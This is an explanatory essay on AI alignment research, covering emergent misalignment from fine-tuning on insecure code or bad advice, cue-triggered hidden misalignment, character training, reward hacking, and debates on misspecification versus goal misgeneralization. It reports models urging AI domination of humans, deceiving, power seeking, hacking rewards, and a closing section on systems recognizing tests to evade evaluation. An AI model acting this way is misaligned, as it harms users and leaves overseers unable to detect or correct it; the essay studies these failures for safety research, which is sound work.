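The best-known result of this kind surprised the researchers who found it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that didn't mention security. Each answer consisted only of code with a security hole in it, with no comment or warning. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, roughly as expected. But its behavior also changed on subjects unrelated to code. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and first reported it in a preprint in February 2025.

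To measure the effect, the researchers asked eight open questions many times, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The share was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models.

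Three control conditions narrow down the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code, in answer to the same requests, stayed aligned. Fine-tuning on code is therefore not enough.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but didn't volunteer harm elsewhere. The insecure-code models mostly did the reverse, and went on refusing openly harmful requests.
- Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code also stayed aligned if the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

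The last control is the most informative, because the answers are identical and only the reason for giving them differs. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the training answers matters more than their content.

Nor does the effect need code. The same team had a model with instructions to be evil continue sequences of numbers, then removed the instructions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences. Many contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The result was again misaligned, most strongly when the researchers worded their questions in the format of the training data. Base models showed the effect too, so it can't be a by-product of post-training. (The rates for base models are less certain, because they answer everything in code and it is hard to say whether a malicious line of code is a misaligned opinion or just more insecure code.)

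### Bad advice of other kinds

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. After fine-tuning on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

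Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning. They let a reasoning model write its own answers and rewarded the inaccurate ones, rather than showing it wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so it can't have taught the model in any detail how a malicious assistant talks. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The models trained this way sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

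The researchers looked for such a representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona". Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

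Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

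### Training as the choice of a character

These findings fit an explanation that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out and named, though they say that many others had the idea before. Pretraining gives a model a large repertoire of characters, drawn from the real and fictional people in its texts, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. One can write this as

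$$P(c \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

where $c$ is a character, $x_i$ a request and $y_i$ the answer in the training data. $P(c)$ is how likely the character was after the earlier stages of training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 49 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious. A conscientious programmer leaves a security hole in the code without mentioning it 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. One such answer, as in the original experiment, brings the odds to about even, and a second brings them to about 51 to 1 in favour of malice. In the control, the user asks for insecure code for a security class. Both characters would supply it equally often, so the odds would stay at 49 to 1.

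If a careless programmer also leaves holes 50% of the time, the odds between careless and malicious are the same after 6 million examples as after 6,000. The maze with red doors has the same ambiguity. The fine-tuning data can't resolve it, so pretraining has to.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment that is broad but uneven across questions. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the fine-tuning helps to predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. When they varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data just as well but kept better values elsewhere, they found no strong example. Perhaps a narrow solution, in which the model writes bad code but otherwise keeps its values, is harder for training to reach.

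*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two alternatives to this explanation, one based on the intent or context that the data imply and the other on properties of the training process, and treats the question as open. Intent and character are hard to tell apart, since a character is partly a set of intentions. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether a model could have some agency of its own outside the character.

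### Misalignment that depends on a cue

The first reports on how to counter the effects of bad training data were encouraging. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Betley and colleagues report that the same work found no broad misalignment unless at least 75% of a mixed dataset was insecure code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that these figures depend on how the questions are worded. They repeated such remedies, confirmed that the models now answered the usual questions well, and then reworded the questions to resemble the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on recipes that included a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish and were otherwise harmless. The models gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of their answers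 were misaligned when it was a fishing trip. In models fine-tuned on insecure code, an instruction to format the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python triggered misaligned answers.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
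| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users asked for | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code that users asked for | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |

Mixing in harmless data mostly hid the problem, but training on harmless data afterward nearly removed it. The last two rows qualify the result of the original control condition. A request for insecure code prevents broad misalignment in ordinary conversation, but GPT-4.1 still misbehaved when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class.

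A third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, uses the same logic as that control. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that explains the bad behaviour away, so that it no longer counts as evidence about the Assistant's character. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the identity of Adolf Hitler when a question comes in a certain format. Without the remedy, the model gave Hitler as its name 31% of the time. After they retrained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies almost never did so. But when the prompt included that instruction, the rate was close to 100%, and it was substantial even with the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results for one prompt ranged from 0% to 90% across copies that differed only in their random seed. A differently worded inoculation worked much better.

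In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculating instruction. With that instruction present, about 12% of its answers were misaligned when it had written the training answers itself, compared with about 22% when another model had written them. Models write their own answers during reinforcement learning, so the lower figure may be closer to what happens in commercial training.

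### How solid is the effect?

Several groups have now produced emergent misalignment in many models, so there is little doubt that it exists. It is less certain how large the effect is and how easily it can be cured. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment, and at first 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model and even protect it against the second round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers evened out the lengths, most of this rapid cure disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They also found no consistent link between the model's behaviour and the abrupt internal shift that earlier work had reported.

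Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than people had claimed. Their experiments used one model and mainly one kind of advice, and they cast more doubt on the quick cure than on the effect itself. But if answer length can make that much difference, a particular percentage is weak evidence unless the experiment controls for length.

Another reservation is that most of the datasets were written by language models told to give bad answers. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on incorrect answers written by people, and saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary human mistakes may be much weaker evidence of bad character than answers written by a model imitating malice.

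### Is it goal misgeneralization?

Betley and colleagues say no. They describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and without a goal.

The skills do seem to survive. A model that behaves properly again after a few hundred examples comes close to passing Shah and colleagues' test of quick retuning, though the doubts about quick cures still apply. A stable goal is much harder to find. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers four times out of five, and nobody would say that a mouse had the goal of reaching the corner if it went there in only a fifth of its mazes. Most of the tests also measured only what the model said. Betley and colleagues did find that it made more unethical choices on a benchmark of social decisions and was more willing to deceive, but a model that recommends enslaving humanity in reply to an idle question has not acted to bring that about.

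The training signal was also wrong, at least by the standards of anyone who wants a good assistant, because every answer in the insecure-code data harmed the user. The restated argument is about correct rewards, so most of these experiments are closer to misspecification whose effects spread well beyond the training examples. The exception is the version where users asked for insecure code. Each training answer was what the user wanted, but GPT-4.1 still gave harmful answers in a somewhat different situation. Of these experiments, this one most resembles goal misgeneralization, but rates of 7.1% in one model and 0.3% in another are weak evidence of a learned goal.

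Emergent misalignment is better evidence of how far learned values are likely to be from the intended ones. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on bad car advice have similar results, and the same few internal features control them. The results should be unrelated if training picked at random from a huge space of bad goals. Instead, the models behave like villains that people have written about. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. They consider it extremely implausible that its training had rewarded such a goal, and suppose that it came from stories about AI.

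This fits the expectation that pretraining makes models more likely to have familiar human faults and less likely to have alien goals. That is only moderately comforting, because the stories in the pretraining data include some about machines that take over the world.

### Training a good character

The same mechanism should work for good characters. AI companies rely on it in *character training*, the part of post-training that shapes an assistant's traits and apparent values. Anthropic bases its version on *Constitutional AI*, in which a model criticizes its own answers using written principles. The companies haven't published full details of this training.

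In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first public version of character training and tested how well the trained characters hold up. They wrote 11 short constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for characters such as sarcastic, poetic, "loving", "flourishing" (devoted to the good of humanity) and deliberately "misaligned". They trained three small models on each constitution. They first had a larger model answer in character and trained the small model to prefer those answers. They then had the small model generate 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained it on those.

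In the main test, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits in its next answer without revealing its choice, and a second model judged which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices among roughly 150 traits, they ranked each model's preferences. The constitutions name only the traits that the researchers wanted, but training also suppressed the opposite ones. The three models began with rather different preferences, but training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. This convergence is encouraging because early preferences often survived later training in Brown and Young's mazes, although the method here was designed to change a model's whole character rather than a single goal.

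Maiya and colleagues also tried to make the models drop their characters. They told the models, for example, to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves, then checked whether a classifier could still recognize the character from the answer. On average, the classifier recognized trained characters more reliably than characters produced by an instruction or by adjusting the model's internal activity. In another test, the untrained model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued. The classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 on the continuations for two of the models and 0.86 for the third. For models trained without the self-written material, it scored between 0.66 and 0.84.

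So the character holds outside its training data, but it is less clear whether it amounts to a set of values. When a user asked where to buy steroids, models with five different characters all declined, each in a different tone, and the researchers say that character training changes manner more than content. If a model had a loving tone but no concern for the user, their tests would detect this only if it showed in the wording. The models were also small (under 10 billion parameters), and other models did most of the judging.

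Skills mostly survived here too. Scores on five standard tests changed little for the loving and flourishing characters, apart from a few shifts in both directions. The exception was the misaligned character, for which one model's score on a set of science questions fell from 59.2% to 41.9%. This character's constitution encourages subtly misleading answers, so the drop seems to be the clearest case of the training affecting content, even in a multiple-choice test that looks nothing like a conversation. The training could also have damaged the model's knowledge, and we can't tell the two apart from the score.

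### Ten failures and their remedies

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured good conduct more directly. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including flattery, deception, power seeking and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a model into harmful compliance). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a small model for about half an hour per attempt. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

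The agents tried to raise a score over three to five benchmarks for the fault. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which lowers the score of methods with uneven results across benchmarks. If a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is 0.17. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions.

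They tested generalization in three ways. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method improved on the untrained model for all ten faults. In conversations of one, three and five turns, where another model staged situations to provoke the fault, the selected methods did better in almost every case. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but this test measures whether a method works on other models, not whether one model's conduct carries over to new situations.

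Two of their side results bear on premise (2′). The improvement didn't generalize when agents optimized only one benchmark, but it did when they optimized several that tested for the fault in different ways. Moving the coin around in CoinRun had the same effect. In another run, the researchers accepted only methods that a judge rated as novel. These scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual methods, but in the staged conversations they did much better against power seeking and worse against flattery. So two training methods can score equally well on the measure they optimize and still lead to different conduct elsewhere.

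An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to raise the alignment score of a larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This is weaker evidence of generalization than the tests on small models, because the agent had been optimizing that same score and the early version had already had some training with alignment-relevant data.

These results are not goal misgeneralization, because the behaviour spread in the direction the researchers wanted. They count against the view that training on behaviour produces good behaviour only where someone has checked. But Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks as proxies, and they studied only faults that people could already measure. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of making an assistant.

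### How far a small change spreads

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples can change how it behaves on subjects the examples never mention. Examples of insecure code can make its behaviour worse, and examples meant to correct known faults can improve it. So few examples probably have such a broad effect because pretraining has already linked the behaviours. In life and in fiction, someone who sabotages your code is also likely to give you bad advice, and someone who admits an awkward truth on one subject is likely to do so on another.

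The spread can also stop at a boundary that nobody intended. A model trained on poisoned fish recipes and other, harmless recipes can fit the data by being malicious in general or only when the sea comes up, and Dubiński and colleagues' models mostly did the second. Training for good conduct is ambiguous in the same way. If developers teach honesty and restraint mainly in short conversations, a model that behaves well everywhere earns the same reward as one that behaves well only in short conversations. Maiya and colleagues tested brief exchanges, and Chen and colleagues' standard audits lasted at most five turns. Assistants now work on their own for hours with access to other software, and neither study shows whether the trained character lasts that long.

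Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to try because they had chosen the bad data themselves. A developer who doesn't know which examples in a large training set led the model to learn the wrong thing would have to guess which cues to try.

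## Whether mistakes in the reward remain a separate danger

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers picked bad training answers on purpose. Developers can also reward bad behaviour by accident, but premise (1′) assumes that they reward only good behaviour in training. That assumption isolates the problem of generalization, though nobody has shown it to be true. If developers often get rewards wrong, misspecification is still a separate danger, as the classic argument said.

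### An exchange about perfect optimizers

James Fodor's critical 2020 review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, put the risk from AI considerably lower than Ord had. According to *Collection of discussions of key cruxes related to AI safety/alignment*, a reading list on such disagreements, Rohin Shah, later joint lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, pushed back on the review. Shah and Ngo argued at length in the comments. Both were worried about AI, but for somewhat different reasons.

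Shah defended an argument from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. AI researchers aim to build systems that do as well as possible by a given specification, such as a reward function. The best possible policy for such a specification would usually involve gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. So if researchers keep this aim and fully achieve it, they will very likely cause human extinction. Someone who expects advanced AI to go well without a change of aim therefore has to believe that researchers will fail to achieve it, and Shah found that combination of beliefs strange. His point was that somebody has to do the work of changing the aim. He wasn't estimating the probability of extinction, since researchers may well make that change.

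Ngo replied that a whole field doesn't have a stated aim, and that training gives the specification to the learning algorithm, not to the AI. He also thought perfect optimization was the wrong thing to worry about. He compared Shah's argument to a warning against building ever bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole. That has little to do with why bombs are dangerous, even if it is true. With AI, he thought inner misalignment was "the thing which might kill us", and that a perfect optimizer with a wrong specification was only very loosely analogous to it. He placed wrong rewards for imperfect optimizers somewhere between the two.

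His best example was a network trained to classify CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. In theory, the network might get the highest score by tampering with the scoring. But it would memorize the pictures long before it learned to do that, even with a learning algorithm many times better, because nothing in the training pushes it towards intelligence or gives it any concept of tampering. A wrong reward can cause a disaster only if the system also has a great deal of information about the world.

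Shah answered that he would stand by his claims even if he replaced "perfect" with "significantly better than human", by which he meant better at pursuing goals, not better at adjusting a network. He also said that if he knew a bomb of some size would destroy the Earth, but didn't know what size, that would be a good reason to stop building bigger bombs.

His two main concerns were wrong rewards and poor generalization. If poor generalization stopped being a problem, he would still be worried, though his estimate of the risk would fall significantly. Eliminating wrong rewards would lower his estimate by less, because he expected people to work on reward errors by default. He granted that commercial incentives might reduce the value of extra safety work by a factor of ten, and thought this applied to generalization too, but less strongly.

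So both were more worried about generalization. Ngo gave a reason that still seems right. A company can pay for more and better labels, but it doesn't know how those labels will affect the goal the system learns, so it has no easy way to buy more safety. Ngo's CIFAR example is less convincing now, because a language model learns a great deal about the world from pretraining, including how people train and score AI systems.

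### Three routes to a wrong goal

Ngo's later work gives reward errors a larger part. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a future general-purpose system that developers pretrain and then fine-tune with human feedback. They expect such a system to be more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes together with reward, and they give three reasons why a misaligned goal might do so:

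- The reward contains the same mistake across many tasks. If supervisors often score answers on the basis of their own false beliefs, being convincing earns more reward than telling the truth, and the system may learn to be as convincing as possible.
- The system becomes fixated on the mechanism that delivers the reward, such as the number a supervisor records. Tampering with that mechanism can produce a high score under any reward function, so this can happen even if the reward is correctly specified.
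- Some feature of the training tasks happens to go together with reward. Many real tasks require resources, for example, so training might consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them.

The last of these explains the behavior seen in the games with coins and keys. Ngo and colleagues think any one of the three could be enough.

An invented example shows how a consistent mistake differs from the ambiguity in those games. A system answers 1,000 questions and earns a point whenever its supervisors approve of the answer. If the supervisors are always right, a system that tells the truth and a system that says what the supervisors believe both earn 1,000 points, and inductive bias determines which one training produces. If the supervisors share a false belief that affects 50 of the questions, the truthful system earns 950 points and the system that says what they believe still earns 1,000.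 Better optimization then rules out the truthful system, whereas in the coin game it would have ruled out the character that only runs right. If the supervisors had made 50 random mistakes instead, both systems would have earned about 950 points and neither would have had an advantage.

Replacing a written reward with human judgements doesn't prevent this. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, people scored videos of a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and people gave it high scores. Because the raters saw the scene from one angle, their scores contained an error that the policy could learn, even though nobody had written down an incomplete goal.

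More capable systems may be better at finding mistakes in the reward. Ngo and colleagues point to studies in which small language models mostly ignored false labels in the examples they were shown, while larger ones picked up the pattern and produced more falsehoods. Those labels were in the prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about rewards in training. They also found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about its own architecture and training. A system with such knowledge could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a faulty reward only where it predicts that supervisors won't notice. Penalizing the exploits that supervisors do catch may just teach it to use subtler ones.

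Ngo and colleagues' position paper is about systems that don't exist yet, and they acknowledge that many of their concepts are still informal. Their most useful suggestion for the restated argument is that the routes can reinforce one another. A system that often gains reward by exploiting mistakes may start to reason habitually about how to influence its feedback, and could continue to do so when the reward is correct.

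### What would the reward have been?

We need a way to tell the two problems apart before we can say how much of the danger comes from each. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay that compares several definitions, begins with the same counterfactual test as Langosco and colleagues. Under this test, the problem is misspecification if the original reward would have scored the bad behaviour highly, and goal misgeneralization if it would not.

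The test works well for CoinRun, where the reward is a line of code, but less well when the scores come from people. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). Human programmers compare the requests and merge the good ones, and their judgements train the system. Much later, the system steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click "merge" on whatever it submits.

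Suppose the programmers judged every request correctly during training. The bribed merges' score would then depend on what the reward was. If the reward was a programmer's honest opinion of the code, the merges would score low and the system has misgeneralized, which is how Shah and colleagues describe it. If the reward was whether somebody clicks the button, the merges would score high and the reward was misspecified. In training, people clicked the button exactly when they thought the code was good, so the training records fit both descriptions equally well.

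Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one designers intend, the one they use to build the system, and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. In the pull-request story, nobody has said exactly what the second objective is.

Specialists find such cases confusing too. A researcher gave a similar story to more than ten people who work full-time on alignment, and most called it outer misalignment. He then gave them a version in which the system had been planning its takeover during training and wrote useful code only to win trust. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. Because the second story only adds a detail to the first, anyone sure of the second answer should at least have called the first story ambiguous.

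Even when there were real raters, it is sometimes unclear how they would have answered. In the doubtful case of InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, one of the model's creators told Shah and colleagues that the ratings of informative answers to harmful questions were probably noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. The result of the test would then depend on the rater. In stranger circumstances, as a commenter on *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* points out, it may be unclear what applying the reward process would mean.

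A more basic objection, which also affects cases where the answer is clear, is that a reward nobody gave can't have influenced the system. The two training runs in the maze with red doors produced identical policies because the rewards for doors and for red things never differed. Suppose each policy then ignores a blue door and walks to a red wall. The test finds goal misgeneralization in the run that rewarded doors and, if nobody wanted the system to seek red things, misspecification in the run that rewarded red things, even though the two systems have exactly the same parameters. Correcting the second reward would also change nothing unless the developers put blue doors or red walls into the training mazes.

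### Whether a narrow training set is a mistake in the specification

*Outer vs inner misalignment* therefore suggests classifying failures by their causes instead, by asking how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the bad behaviour. Suppose that reviewers had wrongly merged 20 of 10,000 pull requests, and that correcting those 20 scores would have prevented the bribery. That would be a clear case of misspecification. If the system's inductive bias was so strong that the bribery would have happened despite almost any change to the scores, it would be a clear case of misgeneralization. Most failures probably have both causes to some degree, and the essay calls its classification rough.

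It also leaves out something else that developers control, which is the choice of training situations. The robot that throws a child's toys in the bin can be described in two ways:

- Every score in the simulated houses was correct. The robot learned to empty floors when it should have learned to tidy as the owner would like, so it misgeneralized.
- The developers specified the task through their choice of houses as well as their scores. They left out houses with toys on the floor, just as someone writing a goal might leave out a clause about toys, so they misspecified the task.

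Both descriptions are accurate. *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* adopts the strongest version of the second, claiming that if the learning algorithm works properly, any failure to generalize from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure. On this view, contraception is an outer alignment failure of evolution, though other writers use it as a standard example of inner misalignment.

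*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* treats the boundary between the two as a matter of convention. Developers have to decide what the reward function should cover and what they expect the training process to handle. It would seem absurd to write a rule against kidnapping into the reward, or to supply training data about it, for a system with a narrow job. But if the system can do almost anything, leaving kidnapping out of the reward looks like an oversight.

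For practical purposes, it may be better to ask whether the situation came up in training and, if it did, whether the score was right. If the score was wrong, the developers need better feedback. If the situation never came up, they need more varied training or a learning method that favours the intended goal. But "right" can mean that the score rewards good behaviour or that it rewards good behaviour done for good reasons. By the stricter standard, reviewers who merge useful code from a system that is only trying to win their trust have given it the wrong score. Scoring a network's internal activity as well as its actions might make such mistakes correctable, but proposals for doing this are still speculative.

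This makes the step from (1) to (1′) smaller than it looked. If designers state the goal partly through the training situations, they still leave out the situations they don't train on.

### When a system learns to cheat

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting a mistake in how the reward is defined. On a programming task with automatic tests, for example, a system may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Developers could correct each exploit separately if the damage were limited to the task where it occurred. The experiments with insecure code suggest that the damage might spread to other tasks, but in those experiments people chose the bad answers. A faulty reward might have a different effect when the system discovers the exploit itself.

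MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic team trained models from pretraining through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in environments that Anthropic uses to train its real products. Models that discovered reward hacks there went on to behave badly in ways unrelated to the coding tasks.

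This failure had both causes. The rewards were wrong because they gave high scores to cheating, and the models carried what they learned into situations where nobody had rewarded anything bad. Correct rewards would have prevented the failure, and so would a learning process that confined the effects of cheating to coding tests.

Later results are mixed. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for the effect outside a company's production training and found some of it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a model that learned to hack rewards in some contexts and could sometimes find new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but did not become broadly misaligned. The model seemed to generalize very little beyond seeking success or reward when that was fairly easy.

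Wang and colleagues had looked at the same question in their study of bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of reward hacking in coding tasks and compared it with a version trained on records without hacking. Both versions gave misaligned answers 0% of the time on the main test, but the "toxic persona" feature was noticeably more active in the version trained on hacking, even on test questions it answered acceptably. They suspected subtler effects, then tested for deception and concluded that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour.

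The studies may disagree partly because MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained on synthetic documents, whereas the study that found no broad misalignment used only reinforcement learning. If training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, then training on documents about cheating should affect what a model learns about that character from its own cheating. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in other ways, such as their models and tasks.

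The paper that found no broad misalignment is less reassuring than its title suggests. A model that looks for easy reward in new environments, and sometimes finds exploits it was never trained on, has learned something closer to "get a high score" than to "solve the problem". This is a narrower change than broad misalignment, but it looks more like a goal, because the model uses its skills to pursue the same thing in different environments. Under the counterfactual test, this behavior counts as misspecification where the new environment's scoring has a similar flaw, and as goal misgeneralization where the scoring is sound and the attempt to exploit it fails.

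### What is left of premise (1)

The part of premise (1) that requires designers to state a whole goal no longer holds. Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, argues that they don't need a reward that captures everything they want, either. A reward shapes the network during training, and it can shape it well even if a clever system that maximized the reward directly would be disastrous. He thinks that writing a reward that is safe to maximize is harder than solving the actual alignment problem. If he is right, an incomplete reward isn't dangerous merely because it is incomplete, and Shah's 2020 argument is much weaker, because it assumes systems that are optimal by the specification they were given.

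But Turner's point doesn't help with the supervisors who share a false belief, because their rewards train the system to say what they believe. Where people can't judge behaviour correctly, they are likely to make mistakes that a capable system can predict, and training then favours a system that exploits those mistakes. This can happen entirely within the training distribution, so perfect generalization wouldn't prevent it. In this narrower form, premise (1) still describes a separate danger.

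The remedies for misgeneralization make mistakes in the reward more important. Moving the coin around worked in CoinRun because the game gave the correct reward wherever the coin was. To rule out proxy goals in an assistant that works alone for hours, developers would have to train it on tasks that take hours, and somebody would have to score the results, which is harder than scoring short conversations. Each new kind of situation that developers add to training makes misgeneralization less likely, but it also gives them another chance to get the reward wrong.

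Shah expected people to work on reward errors by default. That is reasonable for errors that annoy customers, but much less so for errors that customers share with the raters, such as preferring to be told they are right. A company that corrected those errors might find that its customers liked the product less.

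## Whether a wrong goal would be noticed in time

A wrong goal does lasting damage only if nobody corrects it in time, whether it came from a faulty reward or from a correct reward that was consistent with several goals. According to premise (4), people will notice the error too late, as they do in Bostrom's story of the sealed test. Critics think real development would give people much more warning.

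### Small failures first

The case for this in the 2020 interview is a real prediction, because when Garfinkel recorded it, hardly any AI system could act on its own outside a game or a laboratory. His argument has four steps:

- AI improves gradually, and at any time many systems of different abilities are in use.
- If learned goals tend to come apart from intended ones when circumstances change, this will happen in weak systems and minor uses too, so small failures will come before large ones.
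- Developers will see the small failures, and they won't plough ahead with a method that they have watched fail.
- They will therefore have time to find remedies before any system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

Some invented numbers show why this is persuasive. Suppose each failure independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic. The chance that at least 100 lesser failures come before the first catastrophe is then $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. Nobody has to foresee the problem, because the lesser failures will reveal it.

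The calculation assumes that the share of catastrophic failures stays the same. If abilities jump, the next system may be able to do damage that none of its predecessors could, and their record would be a poor guide to its failures. Small failures are also useful only if what people learn from them applies to the large ones. Moving the coin around in training corrected the CoinRun agent, but that is little help in correcting an assistant that works alone for days.

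### A system with a reason to hide

Defenders of the classic argument reply that the most dangerous systems wouldn't produce the small failures that the calculation above relies on. A system preparing for Bostrom's treacherous turn would avoid them, because its developers would retrain it if they noticed any.

Garfinkel answered that skill at deception also develops gradually, so people would see clumsy attempts before they faced a competent one. Parents similarly learn from the unconvincing lies their children tell before they get better at lying.

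This is plausible, but it depends on which systems make the clumsy attempts. A system that knows it lies badly has a reason not to try yet, so the attempts would come from systems that overestimate their ability or don't consider the risk of getting caught. With many systems in use, some probably will make such attempts. But if developers respond only by training the system until they stop catching it, they may get a better liar, which is the problem Ngo and colleagues raised about penalizing exploits.

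### Tests that a system can recognize

A test can mislead even if the system has no plan to hide anything. Moving a system from testing to use is a distribution shift, since real tasks last longer, real users are less predictable and its actions have real consequences. If the system can tell testing from use, training might produce either the goal "behave well" or the goal "behave well in tests", because both earn the same score, just as going to doors and going to red things did in the maze.

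How much this weakens the evidence depends on how often the system recognizes a test. Suppose a system with a wrong goal misbehaves in 5% of the tests that it mistakes for real use, and never in a test that it recognizes. If it recognizes a share $d$ of the tests, its chance of passing 100 of them without a fault is

$$\left(1 - 0.05(1-d)\right)^{100}$$

A system with the right goal always passes. The last column of the table gives the factor by which a clean record should reduce the odds that the system has the wrong goal.

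| Share of tests recognized | Chance that a system with the wrong goal passes all 100 | Odds of a wrong goal fall by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.6% | 169 |
| 20.6% | 1.7% | 57 |
| 90% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

The 20.6% figure comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In one experimental run, evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test) rose from 2% to 20.6%. On the invented numbers, tests would still be very useful at that level, and would become nearly useless only if models recognized almost every test. The rise is more worrying than the level. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and a count based on that reasoning would then be too low.

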